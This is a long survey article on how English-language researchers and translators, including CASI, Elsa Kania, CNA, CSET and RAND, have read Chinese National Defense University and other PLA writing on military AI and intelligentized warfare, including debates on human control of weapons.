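# English-language studies and translations of Chinese National Defense University writing on military AI

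## The National Defense University's texts and how they reach English readers

The National Defense University (NDU) in Beijing is the highest school of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Its faculty teach the officers who will command China's large formations, and write their textbooks. In recent years they have joined other PLA writers in arguing that artificial intelligence is changing how armies fight. Most English-speaking readers know this literature second-hand, through *Battlefield Singularity*, a 2017 report by the American analyst Elsa Kania, translations from the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force research body, and studies from the American research organisations CNA, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Anyone using the material as evidence of Chinese military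 thinking has to know who wrote a given text, for whom, and how translation or summary may have changed it.

### NDU, AMS and the National University of Defense Technology

NDU takes officers late in their careers. In China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA’s Latest Strategy Textbook* (2021), Joel Wuthnow, a China specialist at the US National Defense University (US NDU), puts the threshold at senior colonel, the rank just below major general. A naval officer who reaches flag rank, for example, goes to Beijing for a course on commanding several services together. Wang and Chang, two instructors at Taiwan's army staff college, counted more than 2,000 senior and mid-ranking officers attending each year, along with about thirty provincial and ministerial officials. They wrote that over 95 percent of the PLA's commanders at corps level and above had trained there. These figures are old, since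 they describe NDU as an adviser to the PLA's general headquarters departments, which Xi Jinping's reforms abolished in 2016. They also describe it as an adviser to the Central Military Commission, the party body chaired by Xi that commands the PLA.

According to Blasko's *Theory Meets Practice* (2026), the permanent faculty are active-duty officers and uniformed civilian professors, many with doctorates, and few have served recently in operational units. Since 2022 the PLA has posted experienced field officers to NDU for two years at a time to make up for this. It tried the same thing in 2003–4, and by 2009 such officers made up about 12 percent of the faculty. The scheme then lapsed, reportedly because the officers in these posts were not promoted. So an NDU professor writing on AI in war is likely to know the theory, and perhaps the American debate, better than the equipment that Chinese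 brigades have.

The Academy of Military Science (AMS), founded in 1958, has a different job from the National Defense University. Wuthnow's *China's "New" Academy of Military Science* (China Brief, 2019) describes its basic purpose as writing the PLA's internal guidance for using forces at every level of war, which Western militaries call doctrine. AMS takes tasks directly from the Central Military Commission and sends reports back to it. It drafts China's defence white papers and publishes the journal *China Military Science*. It has some graduate students, but they receive their degrees elsewhere.

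In 2017 the PLA folded six research institutes, most of them technical, into AMS and gave it a new president, Yang Xuejun, an engineer who had run the National University of Defense Technology. The reformers wanted the people who write doctrine to work with the people who understand the technology. Scholars at AMS suggested to Wuthnow that this effort had made little progress by 2019, and that they still worked largely in their own communities, at scattered sites in and outside Beijing.

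Yang's former university, the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, is easy to confuse with NDU in English, but the two have little in common. NUDT is the PLA's school of science and engineering, so an author there may be building the kind of system that an author at NDU only discusses. In 2015 the *People's Daily* profiled the NUDT researcher Liu Zhong for work on an "external brain" for command and control.

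### Informatization and intelligentization

PLA writers at all three institutions use the same terms for stages of military development. "Informatization" (信息化, *xinxihua*), which some translators render as "informationization", means building a force, and fighting wars, around information technology and networks. The PLA has mainly prepared for an "informatized local war", a regional conflict, most obviously over Taiwan, in which advanced technology supports joint operations such as landings, blockades and precision strikes.

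Intelligentization (智能化, *zhinenghua*) is the stage after that, in which AI and autonomous systems become central to military power. Wuthnow lists robotics, nanotechnology, biotechnology, hypersonic weapons and big data analysis under the term as well as AI, and Chinese military experts have insisted that it means more than AI. Kania finds it hard to define precisely and notes that PLA writers use it in varying, sometimes inconsistent ways. A Chinese call for "intelligentized equipment" therefore does not necessarily mean a call for machine learning.

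The stages also overlap. NDU's 2020 strategy textbook describes intelligentized features appearing within informatized local wars, so in its account the newer stage is growing inside the older one.

### Textbooks, articles, commentary and lectures

The best-known NDU text is the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for senior officers. One to three specialists drafted each chapter, and a central drafting group then revised the whole book. In Wuthnow's judgement, this is why it reads as a coherent work rather than a set of loosely related essays. The same process makes it hard for readers to tell one contributor's view from another's, or to see where they disagreed. Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, then NDU's deputy commandant, led the drafting group for the 2015, 2017 and 2020 versions. By July 2023 he was the university's president, according to the *CV of Xiao Tianliang* (2023).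 He had also served as acting deputy chief of staff of the South China Sea Fleet.

Journal articles are signed by one or a few authors and leave more room for argument. In April 2016, for example, the editors of *China Military Science* summarised a workshop on what the Go match between the AlphaGo program and the champion Lee Sedol implied for military command. Newspaper commentary is shorter and comes from across the PLA. A column on intelligentized war in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, may be written by someone at a naval academy or an army college in Nanjing with no link to NDU. Lectures are closest to a single person's opinion. Hu Xiaofeng, an NDU major general and the chief engineer of China's computer wargaming programme, gave one in 2016 on the difficulties of making command systems intelligent, and it circulated online. Foreign studies quote all of these, often side by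 side, and a footnote that gives only "PLA writings" doesn't show which kind of source is being quoted.

The title *Science of Military Strategy* is ambiguous because AMS and NDU each publish a book under it. The two series have overlapped since the 1990s.

| Year | Institution | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | AMS | First AMS edition |
| 1999 | NDU | First NDU edition |
| 2001 | AMS | Second AMS edition; official English version in 2005 |
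| 2013 | AMS | Third AMS edition |
| 2015 | NDU | New edition, published in April |
| 2017 | NDU | Revision, published in May; 24 chapters, 442 pages |
| 2020 | NDU | Revision, published in August; 25 chapters, 452 pages |

Readers have often compared the two series. Kania (2015), in *The Latest Indication of the PLA’s Network Warfare Strategy*, compared how NDU's new edition and the 2013 AMS volume treat cyberspace. Wuthnow observed that the 2013 volume contains almost nothing on how AI, robotics or big data might figure in strategy. AMS has not published a new edition since, so almost all the discussion of intelligentization in these textbooks comes from NDU.

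That may be deliberate, since PLA contacts suggested to Wuthnow that NDU might now handle strategy while AMS concentrates on lower levels of war. No successor to the 2020 revision has appeared in the English-language literature as of late 2026. CASI, which follows such books closely, lists no newer strategy textbook from either institution, though in 2026 it published an article on an updated PLA space operations textbook in its *China 101 Toolkit Articles*. NDU's last two revisions came after gaps of two and three years, and more than six years have passed since the 2020 revision, so it is quite possible that a newer version exists but foreign libraries have not obtained it.

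### The translation programs

Access used to depend on the publisher or on luck. AMS's own press issued an English version of its 2001 edition, *The science of military strategy* (2005), with a 25-page list of Chinese terms and their English equivalents. No such version followed for the 2013 edition. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, reported in *China’s Science of Military Strategy (2013)* that one of its newsletters had obtained the Chinese text and put it online, which helped people who read Chinese.

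CASI set out to serve everyone else because, according to its launch statement, *In Their Own Words*, the party and the PLA treat Chinese characters as their "first cipher", which keeps their ideas from Western readers. The series would combine expert human work with machine translation. CASI thanked three partners: the China Maritime Studies Institute, which belongs to the US Naval War College; Project Everest, which issues translations under the series name "Foreign Military Thought"; and BluePath Labs, a contractor that researches the PLA for American government bodies. A body that advises the US Congress on China commissioned BluePath Labs' *Personnel of the People's Liberation Army* (Allen, Corbett and colleagues, 2022).

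Project Everest, working with CASI, translated the 2013 AMS edition, which CASI released as the *PLA's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*. The two also produced the *PLA's Science of Campaigns*, a translation of an NDU textbook on the level below strategy that, according to CASI, almost all officers at senior academies study. The textbook's last edition dates from 2006, well before intelligentization became a theme. Another NDU text in the series, a course book on information operations, is also from the earlier period, since it lists the PLA's old General Staff among its contributors. The 2020 textbook therefore appears to be the only NDU book in the series with much on AI.

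CASI translated the *2020 Science of Military Strategy* with its own automated engine, tidied the result and released it in January 2022, about seventeen months after NDU published the original. CASI's staff wrote on the release page that they had tried to make the text accurate and readable but still expected inconsistencies and errors, and that they would welcome corrections. Other writers who quote the book rarely mention this warning.

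Two Washington institutions also translate Chinese documents on a large scale, but little of what they offer is NDU writing on AI. CSET is best known for its work on Chinese technology policy. One typical CSET translation, which CASI reposted, is a set of ethical norms for AI from a state governance committee. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) runs a collection called Interpret: China, which includes two chapters of the revised strategy textbook from NDU's press, one on strategic deterrence and the other on military crises. Neither is about AI, though the first touches on how modern technology has shaped deterrence. Readers can compare both chapters with CASI's version of the same pages.

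CASI said in *CASI Quarterly update #4 for 2025* (2025) that the American government shutdown had slowed its work in late 2025, but its conference in May 2026 drew over 250 people. Its new translations in 2026 include a text on legal warfare, a manual on the campaigns of China's former missile force, and an article on how air warfare will change. As of August, its index of translations still refers readers to the CSIS collection and lists no NDU work on AI newer than the 2020 textbook.

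### What translation does to the words

The title page of CASI's 2020 textbook has "Zkey positionIAN" where the Chinese has 主编 (*zhubian*, "editor-in-chief"), referring to Xiao. Someone, or some script, apparently replaced "hub" with "key position" throughout the file, including the letters inside "ZHUBIAN".

The slip on the title page is harmless and rather funny, but readers could not detect the same replacement in the body of the book from the English alone. Wherever the engine had produced "hub", for whatever Chinese term and in whatever sense, they would now find "key position", which sounds military. A transport hub would become something to seize or defend. A close reading of CASI's exact wording may therefore rest on a phrase introduced by search-and-replace. The broad argument survives such changes well enough, but an inference from one striking phrase is unreliable until someone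 has checked the Chinese.

Other differences reflect choice rather than error. CASI renders 军事斗争 (*junshi douzheng*) as "military conflict", where Wuthnow writes "military struggle", as Kania also did in 2015. "Conflict" is more natural English, but it suggests that shooting has started or soon will. *Douzheng* is an old party word for contention of any kind, and the PLA uses *junshi douzheng* for peacetime activity as well as war. The 2020 textbook, for example, describes strategic reconnaissance and early warning, which go on every day, as an important part of military struggle.

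The choice between "struggle" and "conflict" matters most in headings and stock phrases. Wuthnow's table of contents lists the ninth chapter as "Military Struggle in New Domains". With "conflict" instead, the title would suggest a chapter on combat in those domains, when the subject may equally be competition, deterrence and preparation. The common PLA phrase "preparation for military struggle" describes the routine work of readying a force, but "preparation for military conflict" sounds like planning for a particular war. A reader judging Chinese intentions from CASI's text would get a more alarming picture than the Chinese supports, so "struggle" is the safer translation, even though it is stiff.

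English has no ordinary word for 智能化. The official English version of China's 2015 defence white paper used "smart". Kania preferred "intelligent" or "intelligentized", and chose "intelligentization" for the noun. She says she chose it for consistency, because some official translations in authoritative Chinese journals, *China Military Science* among them, already used it. She lists "intelligencization", "smartification" and "AI-ification" as alternatives and says she is open to debate.

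Other reasons support her choice of "intelligentized". The last character, 化, works like the English ending "-ize" and marks a process of change, which "smart" and "intelligent" do not convey. "Smart" also brings to mind the smart bomb, and so a feature of a single weapon, while PLA writers usually mean a change in a whole force and in war itself. "Intelligent warfare" could be mistaken for a reference to spying, for which Chinese has a separate word, 情报 (*qingbao*). But "intelligentized" looks like a technical term with a fixed meaning, which the Chinese word does not have. It is also unreliable as a search term, since the English white paper of 2015 translates the same three characters as "smart".

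## Elsa Kania's 2017 report, Battlefield Singularity

*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), one of the best-known English studies of the PLA and AI, is about "intelligentized" warfare. It examines how the PLA thought AI would change war, which uses of AI it was pursuing, and how the United States should respond. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where Kania was an adjunct fellow, published the report on 28 November 2017. She worked from openly available Chinese-language press reports, government plans, articles by civilian and military scholars, technical papers and patents. She called the result an initial baseline, "not comprehensive" and "necessarily somewhat speculative".

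The report has 335 endnotes, so a reader can usually find out who made a claim. But where Kania writes that the PLA is funding research on data links for drone swarms, decision aids for fighter jets and human-machine "fusion", she says in the endnotes only that the sources are available on request. Spending is better evidence of what a military is doing than commentary is, but outside readers have to take these claims about spending on trust.

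### What the report claims

Kania's central finding is that the PLA expects informatized warfare to give way to intelligentized warfare, in which AI will matter as much as information technology does now. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, predicted a profound military revolution in March 2017 and warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" In 2015, however, Major General Wang Kebin, a former head of the PLA's informatization department, had described digitalization, networking and intelligentization as three stages of a single information revolution.

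Much of the PLA's urgency came from watching the United States. The PLA had struggled to keep up with the earlier revolution in information technology and feared another "generational gap". Its researchers followed the Third Offset strategy, a Pentagon effort to regain a technological lead through AI, robotics and autonomous systems. They also studied Deep Green, a mid-2000s program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It was meant to help American commanders make decisions ahead of the enemy by generating possible courses of action and predicting the outcome of each.

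Kania thought the PLA was especially drawn to AI for command decisions, war-gaming and training, while American efforts seemed to focus on more immediate, tactical uses, such as processing drone video. Her best evidence on command is an August 2016 article by the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department, which called for AI in the PLA's joint command system. The department has a part in building that system, so its view carries more weight here than a professor's. Kania had less evidence of working systems. According to Chinese press reports, Liu Zhong's team at NUDT had supplied a new command system to some units by December 2015, at least on trial, but she could not tell from the reports how much AI it contained.

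### AlphaGo and the 2016 workshop

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. The PLA has little recent combat experience, so it usually studies other countries' wars for lessons. Kania argues that it also learned from AlphaGo's match against Lee.

PLA writers saw a close likeness between playing Go, an ancient Chinese game, and planning a campaign. In the *PLA Daily* in June 2017, Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao compared the board to the battlefield and the player to a commander. If a program could beat a champion with moves that surprised human experts, a similar program might help a staff plan operations. The Joint Staff Department drew that conclusion in its August 2016 article, citing AlphaGo's victory as a sign of AI's "tremendous potential" in command. Other PLA writers wanted to use the same techniques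 to analyse intelligence faster or to give troops in training an opponent with unfamiliar tactics.

The comparison between Go and war has obvious limits. Both Go players see the whole board and neither can break the rules, while commanders work with partial and often false information. Chen and Zhou recognised part of the problem, pointing out that a military would struggle to assemble enough data about its own forces to train such a system and would find data about an enemy even harder to get. They answered the question in their article's title, whether AI can replace commanders, by saying that the art of command was beyond AI for the time being.

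The workshop that *China Military Science* summarised in April 2016 included participants from AMS, NDU and NUDT. Kania cites the summary in five endnotes to support her account of the excitement over AlphaGo and two broader claims, that the PLA expects intelligentized warfare and that it fears a generational gap. Since three leading institutions took part, the summary is better evidence of a shared interest than one officer's column would be. But it is an editors' digest of a discussion, not an agreed position, and Kania's citations do not identify which speaker or institution was worried about falling behind.

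### NDU authors in the endnotes

Interest in intelligentized warfare at NDU predated AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, though the match may have brought the idea a much larger audience. Pang Hongliang, a professor at the university's Strategic Research Institute, had been writing about the subject since at least the early 2000s, when he published a book on it. His article "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn" appeared in the *PLA Daily* on 28 January 2016, about six weeks before the match. Kania cites the article to show how closely PLA researchers were following the Third Offset.

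Xiao Tianliang, the chief editor of NDU's strategy textbook, also wrote in the *PLA Daily* that January. Kania cites his article, in which he expected unmanned systems, fighting autonomously or alongside crewed ones, to disrupt established ways of operating. She adds that Xiao spoke at a Politburo study session on military innovation in August 2014, chaired by Xi Jinping, and reads this as a sign that his views had received high-level attention "and perhaps support". No other NDU author in her notes has such a direct link to the leadership. But the session took place well over a year before the article, so it is weak evidence that the Politburo endorsed, or even heard, what Xiao later wrote about autonomous combat.

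Kania is inconsistent in crediting an article to Li Daguang, who taught military logistics and equipment at NDU. "Artificial Intelligence Opens the Door to Intelligentized Warfare", dated 23 January 2017, covers the likely military uses of AI: unmanned weapons, support for command decisions, and the extension of human stamina, skill and intellect. Kania credits it to Li alone in one endnote, but to three authors, with Li last, in four others. The first author listed, Zhu Qichao, directed a strategic studies centre at NUDT, so the article is at most partly an NDU text. A second article, from February 2017, appears under Li's name alone. In it he forecast that unmanned weapons would fill battlefields on land, at sea, in the air and in space.

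Kania relies most heavily on a July 2016 article by Guo Ruobing and Si Guangya about the challenges that intelligentization poses for military command. She cites it in six endnotes, more than any other NDU article. It appeared in *China Military Science*, the AMS journal, but Guo and Si both worked at NDU, where Guo headed the department for training and research in information operations and command and Si was a professor. Kania draws on the article for the view that AI will inevitably enter command decisions, the idea of a "command brain", and the proposal to use simulations to study how autonomous weapons might interact.

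#### Hu Xiaofeng's war games

Hu Xiaofeng's work was the closest to engineering at NDU. Hu had researched AI as a visiting scholar at the University of California in the late 1980s and later directed NDU's Simulation Training Center. Under him, NDU developed computerized war games at the campaign and strategic levels to train commanders to judge situations and make decisions. On 24 March 2016, nine days after the AlphaGo match ended, he published an article in the *PLA Daily* on who would win when humans and machines competed in future wars. His lecture that July included a long analysis of Deep Green, and in December he and four colleagues published a technical paper on making military information systems more intelligent.

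Kania reports that by 2017 Hu and other researchers wanted to put AI into the war games, partly to create an artificial "Blue Force". The Blue Force plays the enemy in PLA exercises, as a Red Team does in American ones. An AI opponent would suit a military with little combat experience, because officers could face it repeatedly and it would not have to fight as their colleagues do. Its behavior would still depend on its designers' assumptions about the enemy.

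In September 2017 NDU's Joint Operations College hosted the finals of a national contest in AI and war-gaming, where an AI system called CASIA-Prophet 1.0 beat leading human teams 7 to 1. The result is weak evidence about NDU itself, because the China Institute of Command and Control sponsored the event and the system's name suggests that it came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, a civilian body. Kania doesn't describe the scale of the game or what each side could see, so readers cannot judge from the score how well such a system would cope with a real campaign. The event does show that NDU was willing to host a public test of machines against people.

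#### Conversations with NDU academics

Kania also talked to unnamed NDU academics. They told her that instructors knew the concept of intelligentization and that some had begun to discuss AI when teaching information warfare and trends in future war. One confirmed that Hu was still working on simulations. In another conversation, an academic asked her about Deep Green, which strengthened her impression of Chinese interest in the program. Nobody else can check these conversations, but they support some of the report's most cautious statements, including her judgement that the PLA had no coherent, agreed set of ideas about AI in war.

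### The battlefield singularity and human control

Kania writes that "certain PLA thinkers" expect a battlefield "singularity" (奇点, *qidian*), the idea in the report's title, but she cites one article for it, "Artificial Intelligence: Disruptively Changing the Rules of the Game". Chen Hanghui, who wrote it, was at the Nanjing Army Command College, not NDU or AMS. The military's news site, China Military Online, published the article on 18 March 2016, three days after the AlphaGo match ended.

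Chen uses "singularity" to mean the point at which fighting becomes too fast for human minds to follow, as both sides use AI to decide and act faster. Armies would then have to reorganise, with machines doing most of the fighting while people planned, administered and commanded. The term is usually broader in discussions of technology, where it means the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human understanding.

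Chen was writing from an army college in the provinces, and neither NDU, which trains the PLA's most senior officers, nor the academy that writes PLA doctrine had put the idea forward. That does not make the argument wrong, and its publication on an official site suggests that PLA editors considered it acceptable. Kania cites Guo and Si at NDU for a similar point, that the need for speed could make commanders rely more on AI, but she does not attribute the singularity itself to them. The report's title is therefore evidence of what one officer could publish in 2016, but only weak evidence of what NDU taught or what the Central Military Commission planned.

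Chen's argument also underlies Kania's suggestion, in the executive summary, that the PLA might be less reluctant to take humans "out of the loop" if doing so brought an advantage. A person "in the loop" approves each action. A person "on the loop" supervises and can intervene, while a person "out of the loop" does neither. As Kania paraphrases him, Chen expected commanders to move from being in the loop to being on it, keeping ultimate authority without taking part in every decision. This would greatly change their role but would not take them out of the loop.

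The rest of the case is largely inference from how the PLA works. Its senior commanders tend to distrust their subordinates, and some use modern communications to direct small units themselves, bypassing the officers in between, a practice called "skip-echelon command". Such commanders might prefer a machine to a junior officer. Kania also quotes Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who predicted that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". His remark is a forecast about such regimes in general and adds no evidence about the PLA.

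The comparison with the United States is uneven too. Kania sets the speculation of individual Chinese writers against the Pentagon's official position that humans will remain in charge of lethal force. American officers speculated as well. One of Kania's endnotes lists "On Hyperwar", a July 2017 essay by the retired general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain about combat too fast for human decision-making. If she had compared unofficial writing from both countries, the difference would probably have looked smaller.

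Kania attached substantial hedges to the claim, several of them in footnotes:

- Centralized command could work the other way. Leaders who will not delegate to junior officers may not want to delegate to machines either, and the PLA keeps its missile, space and cyber forces under the direct control of the Central Military Commission.
- The party might see AI as a threat to its own authority. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they criticised the party.
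- Liu Guozhi, the general who predicted a military revolution, considered a combination of human and machine intelligence the highest form of future intelligence. Kania thought it unlikely that the PLA would move to full autonomy soon.
- The PLA probably had no consensus on the question, and it had no formal AI strategy. Technical officers and operational commanders were likely to disagree.

Kania changed her view of centralized command, or at least added to it, between June and November 2017. In June, the online journal The Strategy Bridge published a shorter version of her argument, titled *数字化 – 网络化 – 智能化: China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, which treated centralization only as a reason for the PLA to rely on AI. By November she had added that it could also be a reason not to. Even with all the hedges, there is good evidence that some PLA writers were openly discussing a smaller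 role for humans in combat decisions.

### Later revisions and criticism

Kania returned to Chinese military AI in June 2019, in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. She revised her earlier views most clearly in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution paper published the following April (Kania 2020). She found no clear evidence that the PLA was more inclined than other militaries to remove humans from decisions. She expected it to keep them in or on the loop in the near term, partly because the technology was not ready. She now treated centralized control mainly as a constraint on automation, since party leaders who feared losing their "absolute command" of the army would hesitate to hand power to individual officers, "let alone machines". She wrote that Xi Jinping was all but certain to stay in the loop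 for nuclear weapons.

In some respects, the 2020 paper is no more reassuring than the 2017 report. Kania still thought that speed might one day outweigh safety, and noted that Chinese writers had discussed meaningful human control less than Americans had. She knew of no Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. She had also become more sceptical of Chinese diplomacy. In 2017 she had called China's engagement with the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons encouraging, though she doubted that the PLA would follow it. By 2020 she had examined the definition that Chinese diplomats offered in April 2018, when they proposed banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It covered only weapons that met several criteria, including that nobody could switch them off once they had started and that they struck indiscriminately. Because no military appeared to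 want such weapons, China could support the ban and continue developing the systems it wanted.

However, Kania now saw Chinese military scientists beginning to debate safety, law and ethics, a theme developed further in later studies of PLA journals. AMS had held a conference on the legal issues of military AI in September 2019. Her view of China's ambition changed less, and in a 2021 journal article she again described a PLA that wanted to overtake the American military.

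CSET has criticised English-language studies of Chinese military AI in general for concentrating on official plans and statements by senior officers, which it considers poor indicators of how AI develops in practice and which sceptics can dismiss as "cheap talk". This criticism applies to Kania's use of Liu Guozhi and the national AI plan in the 2017 report. It applies less to her sections on drones, missiles and electronic warfare, where she cites patents, tests and technical papers. To address this problem, Kania proposed in 2020 that the American government translate far more Chinese military and technical writing.

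Later research has supported Kania's caution on one point. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* confirms that the PLA has still not released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and describes the PLA's definitions as deliberately vague. The bolder wording of 2017 still circulates, however. CASI's website reproduces the summary of *Battlefield Singularity* and refers readers to CNAS for the full report, which contains the footnotes on centralized command and the lack of consensus.

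## CSET, CNA and RAND studies of PLA writing and purchasing

Kania chose her sources by judgment. This method suits questions about what an idea means and who is promoting it, but it cannot show how many PLA writers agree. Later researchers tried to find out by collecting articles according to a fixed rule. They also began to study PLA procurement notices.

*Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom 2018), a RAND study published the year after Kania's report, still relied on Chinese-language texts to explain how the PLA expects to win a modern war. In a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Less Attrition, More Precision*, Engstrom wrote that the PLA increasingly sees war as a clash between "operational systems", meaning each side's combination of weapons, units and capabilities. One side wins by disabling the parts that the other cannot do without. Later researchers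 link AI to this idea because finding those parts quickly requires processing a great deal of data. Engstrom organized the study by concept rather than by institution, so it is not a guide to what NDU in particular teaches. RAND does not appear to have published any study devoted to NDU's writing on AI.

CSET started studying contracts and larger bodies of text earlier than most. Ryan Fedasiuk read Chinese military and defence-industry journals for *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020). He then studied PLA purchasing with Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), which identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment. According to CSET's later summary, this research showed that the PLA was acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics, predictive maintenance, navigation and target recognition.

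### Four samples of PLA writing

Four later surveys cover nearly eight years of Chinese writing. CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021) draws mainly on newspaper articles. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Sam Bresnick, 2024) examines journal articles on the obstacles to military AI. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), by the Japanese colonel Takagi and published by US NDU, covers one year of the *PLA Daily*. RAND's *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic journals and the military press.

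| Study | Period | Texts | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollpeter and Kerrigan | October 2017 to December 2020 | 52 articles from six outlets, 69% of them from the *PLA Daily* | Search for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" |
| CSET (Bresnick) | 2020 to 2022 | 59 journal articles, from 130 on military AI | Search of titles and abstracts for AI terms paired with "weapon", "deterrence" or "strategic stability"; the 59 discuss obstacles |
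| Takagi | 2023 | About 370 articles | Military theory articles in the *PLA Daily* |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2024 to July 2025 | More than 100 articles from 16 journals, plus press reports and officers' statements | AI-related work in journals with PLA ties |

The CNA, CSET and RAND studies do not report what share of the authors they examined came from NDU. Pollpeter and Kerrigan give a figure only for AMS, whose authors wrote over a quarter of the 52 articles. Bresnick's list of the most common affiliations ranges from 14 for NUDT to four for the lowest institutions listed. NDU is not on the list, so at most a few of his authors came from there. Wang and colleagues cite one *PLA Daily* article, which they credit to NDU's Joint Operations College, for the view that AI is essential for combining information from land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. The studies' descriptions of "the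 PLA" are therefore mostly about people who work outside NDU.

When the studies do give affiliations, these need checking. Wang and colleagues attribute one article to AMS in one passage and to a combined-arms brigade in another. It may have had writers from both, but the two affiliations carry different weight.

### Who stays in command

Pollpeter and Kerrigan sorted the 52 articles by theme and found cooperation between people and machines in 34 of them. Most of the authors expected people to remain in command, especially of the largest decisions, such as when to start and stop fighting. They argued that people would still design and build the machines, that war is about influencing a human enemy, and that no machine could match a commander's ingenuity. Some relied on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people are the decisive factor in war. An officer writing in a party newspaper has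 good reason to repeat that teaching, so PLA officers may believe it less firmly than the size of the majority suggests.

A minority expected machines to take over as war became too fast and complicated for people. One cited AlphaGo and predicted that AI would take people "out of the loop", a possibility Kania had raised in 2017.

The authors agreed less about direct control of weapons in battle. One wanted commanders at every level to make decisions personally and called total machine autonomy "a disaster for the whole human race". Others would let people choose targets and assign missions, then leave reconnaissance, strikes and damage assessment to the weapons. Another article apparently favoured human control at every step, from observing the enemy to acting. Readers cannot trace that article because CNA's footnote instead cites an essay on Chinese migrants by the historian Wang Gungwu,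 probably because of a reference software error.

Newspaper writers can also be badly informed about technology. One cited unnamed media reports to claim that American forces had used a "brain-control weapon" to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007, and that Russia had built a "zombie gun". Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that opinions in these outlets may not match what the technology can do. Their survey is therefore better evidence of what PLA editors were willing to print about intelligentized warfare than of what Chinese engineers were building.

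### Data, testing and trust

The writers Bresnick studied were closer to the engineering. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of the 59 articles, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. Most of them thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while many American officials feared roughly the reverse. They also believed AI gave China a chance to catch up, and wanted the PLA to pursue it despite the problems they described.

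PLA writers worried a good deal about data. Some at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the navy still kept some records on paper and seldom digitised them. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on exercise data might behave differently in battle. Some writers doubted that anyone could label combat data reliably, because battle is confusing and the enemy tries to deceive. They proposed simulated data, algorithms that learn from small samples, and partnerships with commercial firms.

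The articles in CSET's sample also describe weaknesses in much of the AI's supporting equipment. An official of China's sensor industry alliance rated the industry's products well below the best foreign ones. Data links lacked the capacity for drone video, and underwater vehicles could barely communicate over long distances. The PLA had few common standards for intelligent weapons, and testers could not try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Many authors also distrusted the AI itself, because users could not explain its decisions, an enemy could fool it with altered inputs, and operators might rely on it too much. These authors wanted trustworthy systems partly for ethical reasons, since a faulty one might kill civilians, and partly because soldiers would not use a weapon they did not trust.

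It is less certain how far this amounts to a Chinese admission of weakness. Bresnick selected the 59 articles, fewer than half of the 130 he read, because they discussed obstacles. He also counted recommendations as evidence of shortcomings, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but engineers in any country recommend improvements such as better sensors. Some of the worries may also have come from American sources, since at least twelve of his endnotes cite one article by Zeng Zilin about the American military's adoption of AI.

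Some of the technical complaints are also out of date. The sample ends a month after the release of ChatGPT, and the claim that AI cannot reason about abstract concepts no longer holds. But Wang and colleagues found PLA researchers still complaining about a shortage of military data in 2024 and 2025, particularly for underwater operations and air combat. These PLA researchers also had newer worries, including AI "hallucinations", officers who knew too little about AI, and "information cocoons", in which commanders overlook whatever the system does not show them.

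Wang and colleagues also compared the journals with news of AI in use. PLA units in several regions reported using AI to run warehouses and manage supplies. Wang's team found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using it for faster combat decisions or for cooperating groups of unmanned weapons. In January 2026, however, state television reported that NUDT researchers were testing a system that could let one operator control more than 200 drones.

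### Fear of escalation

The surveys seem to contradict each other on whether PLA writers worry that AI could start or widen a war. Most of the writers CSET cites thought emerging technologies could undermine strategic stability by encouraging pre-emptive strikes and arms races and making escalation harder to control. Pollpeter and Kerrigan found writers who welcomed AI as an aid to striking first, but none who discussed how a first strike might escalate. Takagi lists unintended escalation among the risks that the *PLA Daily* acknowledged in 2023. Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation in 2024 and 2025.

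Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose their texts. Bresnick searched for AI together with "deterrence" and "strategic stability", and people who write about those subjects are bound to discuss escalation. CNA's search terms led to newspaper essays on how to win. Many of the journal articles RAND studied are technical papers on topics such as radar jamming and drone formations, where an engineer has little reason to mention crises. The results show that some Chinese specialists worry about escalation, but they cannot show how common that worry is among the officers who would command AI systems.

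Writers may also find it easier to discuss the danger when another country poses it. Wang and colleagues quote NUDT researchers who warned in 2024 that autonomous weapons would lower the threshold for military action. The researchers' example was an unnamed "hegemonic country", a common Chinese term for the United States.

### What the PLA asked to buy

A request for proposal shows what a unit needs and is prepared to pay for, and a contract award shows that it has chosen a supplier. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and identifies 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract.

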